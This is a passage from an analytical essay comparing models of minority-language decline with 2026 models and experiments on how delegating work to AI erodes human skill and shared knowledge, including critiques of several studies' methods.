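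They concluded that a minority language needs a neighbourhood of some minimum size in which its speakers talk to one another. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Without contact between squares, the model would show no change at all, so contact was certain to appear as the main cause. The small additional effect of schools and parishes is more informative. It doesn't show that schools are unimportant in general, because the study lacks comparable data for 1910 to 1971, which includes the Nazi period, when the authorities deported hundreds of Slovene-speaking Carinthians. The model may also indirectly reflect the effect of status, since German reached further than Slovenian and the model cannot explain why.

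Simulations by Patriarca and Heinsalu, which Seoane and Mira review, show the same effect of neighbourhoods. A minority language with a status of 0.45 died out when its speakers were scattered, but survived and eventually displaced the other language when they started close together.

### Languages as network goods

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan gives an economic reason why a language's number of speakers matters. Each new speaker makes the language more useful to all the others, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. Economists call this a network effect, and de Swaan calls languages "hypercollective goods" because of it. People prefer to learn languages with many speakers and tend to abandon those that are losing them, according to *The Unequal Exchange of Texts in the World Language System* (2020). This can lead to "stampedes" towards another language, as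 de Swaan calls them in *Words of the World* (2001).

He measures the communication value of a language by multiplying the share of people who speak it by the share of multilingual people who speak it, as *Language and culture in Transnational society* (2009) summarises. The second factor matters because multilingual people connect a language to others. Suppose that among 100 people, 50 grew up with language A, 30 with B and 20 with C, and that ten of the B speakers and ten of the C speakers have also learned A. The value of A is 0.70 × 1, or 0.70, since all twenty multilingual people speak it. The value of B is 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.15. If the other ten C speakers now learn A as well, A rises to 0.80 and B falls to 0.10, even though the B speakers still speak the same languages as before.

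Many smaller languages are secure, although this account might lead one to expect the largest languages to absorb all the others. The economist David Clingingsmith estimates that close to 2,000 of the world's 6,500 languages are large enough to be under no threat of extinction. Most people talk mainly to their family, colleagues and neighbours, so they gain little from being able to address a billion strangers, and a few bilinguals can deal with the outside world for everyone else. The network that matters is mostly local, as it was in Carinthia. A large total number of speakers does not protect a language where the local network fails. Quechua is the most widely spoken indigenous language in the Americas, but in Huánuco it was quickly giving way to Spanish.

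### When human work would have a tipping point

This type of tipping point can occur only if the value of human work to one person depends on how many others still use it. In that case, the handover of a role to AI would speed up once enough people had switched, even if AI stopped improving.

Shops with staff may meet this condition. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $160 a day, and the shop earns $4 from each customer who comes because there is a person at the till, so it needs 40 such customers a day to cover the cost. If 45 come, the cashier stays. If six of them start using an AI system to shop for them, the shop loses money on the cashier, and the other 39 lose the service although they did not change their habits. Human-readable records may be another case. An office has good reason to write its files in plain language while many people read them unaided. Once nearly everyone uses AI to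 read them, the office can save effort by switching to a format that only machines can use, but the few people who still read the files themselves would then be unable to.

Much other work does not meet the condition. Someone who pays a person to tutor a child or edit a novel gets much the same benefit whether or not other people use AI, at least while there are enough tutors and editors to choose from. People might still hand all such work to AI, but they would do so because each of them preferred it at the price.

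Falling behind others is not enough to create a tipping point either. In the earlier example of ten translators, those who refused AI earned less as others adopted it, but switching would have doubled a translator's income at every stage. Translators who used AI would therefore not have gone back to working by hand, however few others used it.

To test for a tipping point, researchers could compare towns or firms that have the same AI systems at the same price but start with different amounts of human work. If there is a tipping point between their starting levels, some should keep their staff while others lose them. If the value of human work does not depend on how many others use it, they should all move towards a similar level of human work. The comparison would have to cover a short period or adjust for improvements in AI, because a better system, like a language with rising status, needs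 fewer users before it takes over.

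## Mathematical models of delegation to AI

In the models of language competition, speakers reach a tipping point together because a language becomes less useful to each of them as others stop using it. Much human work does not depend on other people's choices in this way. Several models from 2026 suggest that delegating such work can still have a tipping point, because someone who delegates a task stops practising it.

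### A tipping point for one person

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider a person who faces many similar tasks and delegates some of them to AI. The person's skill θ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and *p* is the share of tasks they delegate. The AI system has a fixed skill θₐ. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

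dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The first bracket compares learning through practice with forgetting through disuse. People learn from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − *p*, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn, 1 − θ. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate and how much skill they have, and Δ sets the speed of forgetting relative to learning. The second bracket compares the person's average error, (1 − θ)², with the AI system's, (1 − θₐ)². Delegation grows when the AI system's error is smaller and shrinks when it is larger, and κ sets how quickly people adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

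The tipping point appears only when people adjust how much they delegate according to their results. Someone who does worse than AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, until they have no skill and delegate everything, while someone who does better than AI delegates less and improves until they have perfect skill and delegate nothing. If people instead delegated a fixed share p of their tasks, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) from any starting level. With Δ = 2, delegating 20% of tasks leads to a skill of 0.67, and delegating half leads to 0.33.

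Between these two stable outcomes lies a balance point that mathematicians call a saddle, because it works like a mountain pass: a small push to either side sends the person down into one valley or the other. Delegation stops changing when θ = θₐ. Skill stops changing when (1 − p)(1 − θ) = Δpθ. Putting θₐ in place of θ and solving for *p* gives the level of delegation at the saddle:

p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ)

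With Δ = 2, the saddle lies at 33% delegation if the AI system's skill is 0.5, at 11% if it is 0.8 and at 3% if it is 0.95. These figures apply to a person exactly as skilled as the AI system. A boundary through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. It slopes upwards, so the more skilled a person is, the more they can delegate without crossing it.

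Small differences near the boundary have large effects. Suppose two people each have a skill level of 0.4, the AI system has 0.5, and the other values are the paper's defaults (Δ = 2, κ = 3). The person who starts by delegating 20% of tasks improves, overtakes the AI system and then gradually stops using it. The person who starts at 30% also improves at first, to about 0.43, but then loses the skill entirely.

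Better AI can hide a person's loss of skill. The table shows the equations' results for a person who starts with a skill of 0.4, both without AI and when delegating 30% of tasks to an AI system with a skill of 0.8. The error is the average over all tasks, including those the AI system does, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Skill with AI | Error with AI | Skill without AI | Error without AI |
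|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

At time 3, the person with AI has lost a third of their skill, but an employer who looked only at finished work would see nothing wrong. The person without AI catches up with the AI system at about time 5. If the AI system were at 0.5, they would catch up before time 1. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI system eventually does worse with it than without it.

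That proof assumes that people eventually reach perfect skill through practice, while the AI system's skill stays constant. If practice could raise a person's skill only to 0.7 and the AI system's were 0.8, a person working unaided would keep a skill that an AI user loses, but would never do better work than the AI user. For tasks at which AI outperforms every human, the model therefore gives a reason to expect dependence on AI, but not worse results.

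Huang and Vishnoi also tried several other versions of the model. In one, people learn something from reading the AI system's output, so those who delegate everything keep some skill, but there are still two outcomes. Nobody has yet fitted the model to real data, and the paper's illustration of how to do so uses invented figures. Huang and Vishnoi suggest testing the model by giving people occasional tasks without AI, estimating each person's position relative to the boundary, and seeing whether this predicts their skill later. They say the proposed mechanism would be wrong if early delegation made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally good.

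### Social pressure and the 85% threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar equation for skill but add pressure from other people to the equation for delegation. If everyone delegates a share *D* of their tasks, has skill *H* and uses an AI system of capability *K*, where 1 is the level of a human expert, then

dD/dt = D(1 − D) [γ(K − H) + δD]

The first term in the bracket is the advantage of AI over the person, and γ sets how strongly people respond to it. The second term is social pressure, with strength δ. In one set of baseline values, γ and δ are equal, so delegation grows whenever *H* is less than *K* + *D*. With these values, social pressure would lead people with a skill of 0.9 to delegate more and more to a less capable AI system, with a capability of 0.6, if half of all tasks already went to AI.

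Park and colleagues' model might describe a company that grades its staff on how much they use AI. But social pressure in the model only pushes people towards delegation, whereas several experiments have found that colleagues think less of people who use AI. In the Abrams and Strogatz model, people respond to how many speakers each language has, so a large majority can protect the old language as well as the new one. Park and colleagues leave out the similar protection that a majority working unaided might give one another.

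Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness in how each person's skill and delegation changed. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but only 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The decline was steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. With other settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

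In the equations, the state in which people have full skill and delegate nothing remains stable until *K* reaches 1, when AI matches the best human. Skill collapses earlier, at 0.85, only in the simulation, and Park and colleagues attribute this to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. The initial skill level may matter as much. The simulated people begin at about 0.8, so an AI system at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. If they started at 0.95, the threshold might well be higher.

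The exact threshold matters less than what the model predicts when AI matches the best human at a task, a relative performance of 1. If the model is right, the skilled state is then no longer stable, and people who delegate even a little will drift towards delegating everything unless something outside the model stops them. Park and colleagues divided AI systems' scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, with 1.00 in medicine. Park and colleagues acknowledge that test scores overstate how well AI does a whole job.

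Park and colleagues also estimated the effect of compulsory practice. With an AI system at 0.90, average skill ended at 0.16 without any rule, 0.22 if people had to do 10% of tasks unaided, 0.31 at 20% and 0.53 at 40%. They say the 20% rule, equivalent to one day a week without AI, preserves 92% more capability. This is correct compared with having no rule, but the simulated people began at 0.8 and would still lose more than half their skill. They would keep about half their initial skill under a 30% rule and about two thirds under a 40% rule.

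Park and colleagues used studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots to estimate how fast people forget, but they had only one figure for each group. An equation with one adjustable rate will always match one figure, so these matches do not test the model. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. For instance, when 38% of pilots failed a task, they counted this as a 38% decline in the average pilot's skill.

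Park and colleagues' larger test uses pupils' mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, and treats the share of people who use the internet as the level of delegation. The model accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. But scores differ much more between countries than they change within one, so assuming that each country kept its 2003 score would probably account for most of the variation too. Nearly all the data predate ChatGPT, and pupils with internet access were not necessarily delegating their mathematics. Park and colleagues say that the analysis cannot establish causes, and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

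The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. According to the supplement, people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get back to 0.5, but solving the equation with the values given there yields about 92. At the baseline rate of forgetting, someone who delegates everything takes about 69 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, so relearning is only somewhat slower than forgetting. People in this model fail to recover their skill because they start delegating again as soon as AI is available, since it is better than they are.

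### Learning that benefits everyone else

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model knowledge that a whole community shares, whereas the models discussed so far treat skill as individual. For example, a programmer tracks down an unusual bug to get her own system working again. If she also posts the solution on a public forum, other programmers benefit, but she gains little from posting it. If an AI system fixes the bug for her, she has no reason to investigate it and doesn't post a solution.

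In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, a doctor needs to understand the disease as well as the patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. AI gives advice only about the individual situation. This effort is more worthwhile when there is more general knowledge and less worthwhile when AI advice is more accurate.

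The shared stock also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be the stock in one period, *E* what people add to it and *d* the speed at which the world changes. The stock in the next period, *X*′, follows

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + d

Suppose *d* is 0.1 and the stock is 5. People must add another 5 to keep it there, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If they add nothing, the stock falls to 3.3 in the next period and 2.5 in the one after.

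Whether the stock can collapse completely depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when the reward for learning changes. When the stock is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square, and the reward for effort is proportional to its square root. If a small stock falls to a hundredth of its size, maintaining it takes a ten-thousandth of the effort, while the reward falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to a thousandth, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, and the stock shrinks to nothing.

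The effect of better AI advice depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Below 4, better advice reduces the shared stock but creates no trap. Above 4, the stock either settles at a high level or vanishes, depending on where it starts, and better advice raises the starting level needed to reach the high one. Once the advice is accurate enough, the high level no longer exists and the stock vanishes wherever it starts.

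An elasticity of 4 is large, meaning that people put in about a third less effort when the reward falls by 10%. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are far lower, although it is easier to skip reading a manual than to skip work. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for learning, so they show how collapse could happen but not that it is likely. Their milder result, which does not require such a large elasticity, is that some AI advice makes people better off, but beyond a certain accuracy the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit.

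Two other assumptions make the results bleaker. The first is that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, so even perfect personal advice doesn't help once the shared stock of general knowledge is gone. The second is that AI adds nothing to that stock. This is wrong for fields such as mathematics, where AI produces new results and a computer can check its proofs. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a constant amount of general knowledge. The stock then never reaches zero, and people put in more effort because they have more to build on, but more accurate personal advice still lowers the stock.

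### Elders and mentors

Everyone in this model lives for one period, chooses once how much to learn and is replaced by an identical newcomer. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain several generations at once, and that older people often teach because they care about their dependants, apprentices or reputation. AI advice does not remove these motives. In the equation, the elders' teaching would add a constant to *E*, as AI's contribution does in the extension, and the shared stock could no longer end at zero.

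Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the number of elders changes over time. People can teach from decades of experience only if they learned the work when they were young. If beginners stop learning in 2026, plenty of experts will still be able to teach in 2036, but far fewer in 2066. Similarly, the grandmothers on Tyneside could supply their families with Chinese only while they were alive. Elders give a community time to respond, and the model should include them, but they can protect it permanently only by training replacements.

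Ide's model has overlapping generations. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. There are as many novices as experts, but each expert who produces anything needs more than one novice, so the least skilled experts get none and their knowledge is lost when they die. The economy grows because the best experts each train several successors.

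In one of the paper's numerical examples, each producing expert needs 1.7 novices before machines take over some of the novices' tasks, and 1.2 afterwards. The novices, who all used to work for the best 59% of experts (1/1.7), are then spread over the best 83% (1/1.2). Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from worse experts and will later be worse mentors themselves. These novices are a little like children who learn a language from people who speak it imperfectly.

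Output jumps by 68% at first, partly because the machines are twice as productive as novices at these tasks and partly because more experts can now produce. But growth falls from 30% per period to 10%. The lead over an economy without the new machines shrinks to 41% after one period and 19% after two. The two economies are level after three periods, and the one with the machines is 16% behind after four. The discount rate in the example implies that a period lasts about ten years, so it would take about thirty years for the economy with the machines to lose its lead.

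Novices want to keep the training places with the best experts but cannot pay for them, because they have no savings and no lender will accept as collateral a skill it cannot inspect or repossess. The most they can offer is to work for free, and automation makes that work less valuable. The best experts therefore replace some training places with machines, even though those places are worth more to society.

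Automation can also have the opposite effect if it reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, because the expert can then take on more projects. In the example, an expert who needs 1.2 novices per project but runs 1.5 projects employs 1.8 novices, up from the original 1.7. The best experts would then train more people, and growth would speed up. Ide thinks the early figures on junior hiring fit displacement better than this scale effect. But those figures do not show where the juniors who were not hired went instead, which is what the theory is about. The theory also assumes that machines do only routine work and never replace the experts' judgement, which is a generous assumption about AI over thirty or forty years.

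In Ide's model, the number of young people in a profession could stay level while what they learn gets worse. To detect failed transmission, researchers would therefore need to follow individual juniors and record whom they work for.

### How the feedback differs from language competition

A model of language shift with a tipping point has the same basic structure as the models by Huang and Vishnoi, by Park and colleagues and, at high elasticities, by Acemoglu and colleagues. Each has two stable outcomes with a boundary between them. A stronger competitor moves the boundary, so people who were safe from decline may no longer be. The models differ in what keeps the decline going and in what would remedy it.

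| Model | How decline feeds itself | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams and Strogatz | Fewer speakers make the language less attractive to others | Raising the language's status or its number of speakers |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Less practice makes a person worse compared with AI, so they delegate more | Early practice, and a cost or delay on delegation |
| Park and colleagues | The same, with added pressure from others who delegate | Compulsory practice and less social pressure |
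| Acemoglu and colleagues | Less shared knowledge makes learning less worthwhile | Less accurate personal advice, and better sharing of what people learn |
| Ide | No tipping point: worse mentors train worse mentors | Paying for training places with the best experts |

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the feedback depends on a person's own practice, so someone who decides to do more tasks unaided keeps their skill even if everyone around them delegates everything. A Gaelic speaker could not save the language alone in this way, because a conversation takes at least two people. A far-sighted person would need no government help to keep their skill, though a short-sighted one might need a small obstacle to delegation. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty to delegation has the same effect as making the AI system seem worse. A penalty of 0.21 on their scale of errors makes an AI system with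 a skill of 0.8 as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, which moves the saddle from 11% delegation to 33%. They also suggest that people could learn to cut back more sharply when AI gets something wrong, and that teachers could mark down AI-generated work they detect.

Shared knowledge is closer to language. A single programmer's contribution to a public forum makes almost no difference to the total, so she has the same reason to stop as one of the twenty families who each bear the whole effort of raising a child in the old language. Telling people about the problem would not solve it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could withhold personal AI advice until the shared stock had recovered and then permanently limit the advice's accuracy. Patients would probably not accept deliberately worse medical advice for the benefit of future doctors. The other remedy, better ways to pool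 what people learn, raises welfare at any level of AI accuracy without making anyone's advice worse. But the accuracy of AI that a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

A remedy that suits one model may also fail in another. In Ide's model, novices need to work beside the best experts, and requiring everyone to do a fifth of their tasks unaided would not provide that. Raising the prestige of human work, an approach taken from language policy, would do little for someone whose skill is already far below the AI system's, because people in Huang and Vishnoi's equations delegate according to results.

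### Power is missing from all of them

None of these models includes political influence, and they leave out voting, taxes, strikes and ownership of the AI system. They measure skill, shared knowledge, output and welfare, and a person who delegates everything to an excellent AI system can still have high output and welfare. Gradual disempowerment, however, is a claim about influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and an institution can stop needing that work even if everyone's skills are intact. For example, if a country made all its accountants practise one day a week without AI, they might remain excellent at accounting even though no company or tax office depended on them.

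A model of disempowerment would need at least one more equation, describing how much institutions respond to people as people do a smaller share of the work. If institutions that respond less to people also do less to protect human work, that would add another feedback loop, and possibly another tipping point. Nobody has measured this relationship, so for now the equation would be a guess.

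## Experiments on tipping points and on skill after AI help

Researchers cannot randomly assign villages to keep or give up their languages. Such a trial would need dozens of similar communities, last two or three generations, and require researchers to decide how parents speak to their children. Experimenters therefore study parts of the process in volunteers, over minutes or weeks. Some experiments test whether a group that shares a habit has a tipping point, and others test whether people who let AI do their work become less able to do it themselves.

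### How a quarter of a group changed its convention

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began to type a different name, such as "Mary", in every round.

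The five groups with less than 25% confederates kept the old name, and by the end only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new one. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed to change the name was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

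Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group can convert the rest, even though agreeing with the majority pays better. In the model, people use whichever name they have seen most often in about their last twelve rounds. If 25% of players always type "Mary", an ordinary player has about a 1.4% chance at any moment of having seen that name in at least seven of the last twelve rounds. If 15% do, the chance is less than 0.1%. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to see "Mary" that often. Switching spreads through the group if the share of players who always type "Mary" is above a certain level. Otherwise, the few people who switch go back.

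In this model, the tipping point is about 24%, but it depends on the assumptions. It rises to 40% if people remember their last hundred rounds. According to the supplement by Centola and colleagues, it falls below 10% if people benefit twice as much from agreeing on the new name as on the old one. A language that leads to better jobs might therefore need far less than a quarter of people to be committed to speaking it.

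In a language shift, the closest thing to a confederate is someone who speaks only one language and so cannot switch to the other, like the grandmothers on Tyneside. The German speakers who moved to Oberwart after the war probably influenced others towards German in a similar way.

### Groups that keep a convention they no longer want

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose convention had become harmful to them. They put 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most of 20 people. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, but in each round anyone who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of permanently switching to prefer green, and everyone knew this. Eventually the whole group would have earned more with green.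 Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for the person with the rarer choice. Students earned about $36 on average, including $10 for turning up.

Let *b* be the extra reward for choosing green and *p* the largest possible penalty. Green becomes the better choice, even for someone who does not expect to influence anyone, once the share of people choosing it reaches

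0.5 − 0.5 b/p

For example, suppose *b* is 14 cents, *p* is $1, and the penalty is $1 multiplied by the share of people who chose the other colour. If 10% choose green, someone who joins them has a 90% chance of meeting a blue partner and paying 90 cents, an expected loss of 81 cents. Someone who chooses blue has a 10% chance of paying 10 cents, an expected loss of 1 cent. Choosing green therefore adds 80 cents in expected penalties but earns only 14 cents more. The threshold is 43% choosing green, where the extra expected penalty falls to 14 cents. If *b* were 40 cents, the threshold would be 30%.

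Some people move early in the hope that others will follow. Allowing for this, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35%.

| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
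| Poll of what players prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten players instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. Most surprisingly, players who could set the penalty themselves set it too high. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers explain that people who still preferred blue began with high penalties to deter change. People who had come to prefer green then raised the penalties too, to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

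People in a language shift seem to have the opposite problem, since they leave a language that many of them would rather keep. But the same trap could then hold them in the new language, because the first person to go back to the old one would have few people to speak it with. The poll's success suggests that learning how many others want to go back would help them. That may not be enough, though, since wide goodwill towards Irish has not led most people in Ireland to speak it.

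With AI, the penalty is colleagues' low opinion of people who use it. If that stigma worked like the penalty in the experiment, few people would use AI at first, and many would start once using it was no longer unusual. But if *b* is larger than *p*, the formula gives a threshold below zero, and people switch regardless of what others do. For example, a programmer who saves half of every working day with AI may use it even if colleagues think that's lazy.

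### How a naming game differs from a language

Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, treats language as the same kind of choice as which side of the road to drive on, since the German and French words for "dog" work equally well as long as people agree on one. Such a choice can change very fast because people want only to match one another, and neither option is better for anyone. Swedish drivers moved from the left to the right in ten minutes on 3 September 1967. The comparison holds for single words, but people often have different reasons for preferring one whole language to another. In Oberwart, for example, a young woman had reasons to speak German that an old farmer did not share.

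A language also takes years to learn, while a player can type "Mary" immediately and return to the old name a minute later. This makes a group's choice in the game easy to reverse, whereas a village that regrets giving up its language after forty years may have no speakers under 40. Professions have the same problem, because a hospital can cancel an AI contract much faster than it can train a surgeon. Players in these experiments also could not use two names at once, as bilingual people use two languages, or choose whom to meet.

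Efferson adds that there may be no tipping point where people tie their identity to what they do, because some will then change readily and others hardly at all. The fishing families of East Sutherland kept Gaelic for generations although their neighbours vastly outnumbered them. The experiments are good evidence that tipping points occur where people gain mainly from matching one another, as may be true when an office chooses a file format. But the 25% figure is no guide to when a community will change its language or a profession will give up its work.

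### Better practice and worse exams

It is easier to test whether AI help weakens a person's own skill, because researchers can randomly decide who gets it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems.

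Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in an ordinary chat window. The remaining classes had a tutoring version of GPT-4, with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not answers. These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimates by Bastani and colleagues:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
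|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five marks out of 100. The version that gave hints more than doubled practice scores and avoided nearly all of the exam loss, but it did not improve exam scores.

The pupils' most common message to ordinary GPT-4 was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question repeatedly, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they had used GPT-4 as a crutch. Its wrong answers might also explain the results, though pupils did not do clearly worse on the exam problems that matched its errors in reasoning. The tutoring version had both the solutions and an instruction to give hints, so the trial cannot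 separate their effects. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one danger but makes it more tempting to ask for the answer.

Pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 did not realise they had learned less, and those who had the hints wrongly thought the hints had improved their exam results. Parents in Gapun similarly did not notice how their own habits were affecting what their children learned. If people misjudge their own learning after a single lesson, surveys that ask workers whether AI has harmed their skills are probably unreliable.

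### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to write two pieces of code with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and then quizzed them. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports that engineers with an AI assistant scored an average of 50%, and those without one scored 67%. The assistant could produce the correct code whenever asked, but the engineers who had it finished only about two minutes sooner than the others, a difference that may have been chance. Several spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes writing questions to it.

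Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four engineers who had it write all the code finished fastest, in under 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

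The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors. This counts against the hope that people who stop doing a job can still judge whether AI has done it well. The Inuit in Labrador who understood Inuttitut without speaking it could notice many errors, but they had presumably heard the language for years, while the engineers had about half an hour with Trio. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned to debug because they made more errors and had to fix them. Someone who has never done a job may therefore be worse at judging it than someone who used to do it.

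### Mixed results across 52 studies

Some trials find no loss. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, notes that almost all the promising uses came with caveats. Some papers that average the results of many studies are more favourable, but Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that a new review found them deeply flawed.

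A few of the 2026 trials tested students again later. Walker and colleagues describe one by Heldreth and colleagues, in which American high school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Contractor and Reyes also found lasting gains among American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material. The longest delay in these two trials was about a week. Oreopoulos and colleagues found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test in American schools.

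Contractor and Reyes also found that students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost the advantage when they later wrote one unaided. This result is milder than the one in Turkey, since these students did not gain a skill but did not fall behind either. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the way students used AI caused the difference.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied students using an online mathematics platform outside a trial. According to FutureEd, their working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", appeared in June 2026. Students can easily copy a text problem into a chatbot, but entering a graph is harder. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practising text problems than graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. Comparing the two kinds of problem rules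 out many other explanations, such as a general decline in effort after the pandemic, but not a change that affected only text problems, such as worse reading.

### Adding a language without losing one

A child can learn a second language without losing the first. In the 1960s, some English-speaking parents in St Lambert, near Montreal, persuaded a school to teach their children almost entirely in French from the start. Within a few years, the children's English was about as good as that of children at English schools, and their French was much better. They still spoke English at home and later had some of their lessons in English.

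Linguists call it additive bilingualism when people learn a new language and keep their old one. In subtractive bilingualism, the new language takes over the settings where children would have practised the old one. Families of Mexican origin in Southern California lost Spanish in this way over several generations.

The trials of AI help broadly fit this distinction. Pupils who got hints and engineers who asked only about concepts still had to work out the answer, and they later did about as well as people who had no AI. Those who left the thinking to AI practised less and mostly did worse. AI help may therefore not harm skill if people keep doing the part of the work they need to learn, just as French did not harm the English of children who kept using English.

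The children in St Lambert could take their French anywhere, but a person who loses access to an AI system keeps only what they learned while using it. People under time pressure may find it hard to keep doing the thinking themselves. The engineers who asked only about concepts finished less than three minutes after those who delegated everything, but the gap would be far larger where an AI system can do a day's work in five minutes.

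### From one lesson to a working life

Most of these trials tested people within minutes or days. A loss of five marks after one lesson might grow over the years if each topic builds on the last, or it might disappear when pupils revise for an important exam. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last long term.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed more of a practice style that may indicate AI help improved more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those who moved towards this style even tended to do better without AI. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. Or perhaps, because the contests do not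 allow AI, the people who reach them are those who were learning well anyway.

The trials also test only half of the feedback loop that Huang and Vishnoi describe. They show that delegation can lower skill, but not that people with less skill then delegate more, because the researchers decided who had AI and for how long. The occasional tests without AI that Huang and Vishnoi propose could cover the whole loop if people chose how much to delegate.

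Most of the participants were learning something new, which makes them more like children who never learn a language than adults who forget one. The evidence on experts comes mainly from records of their work, such as a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. In such records, it is much easier to observe people using the skills they have than forming new ones, a weakness that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock–formation gap".

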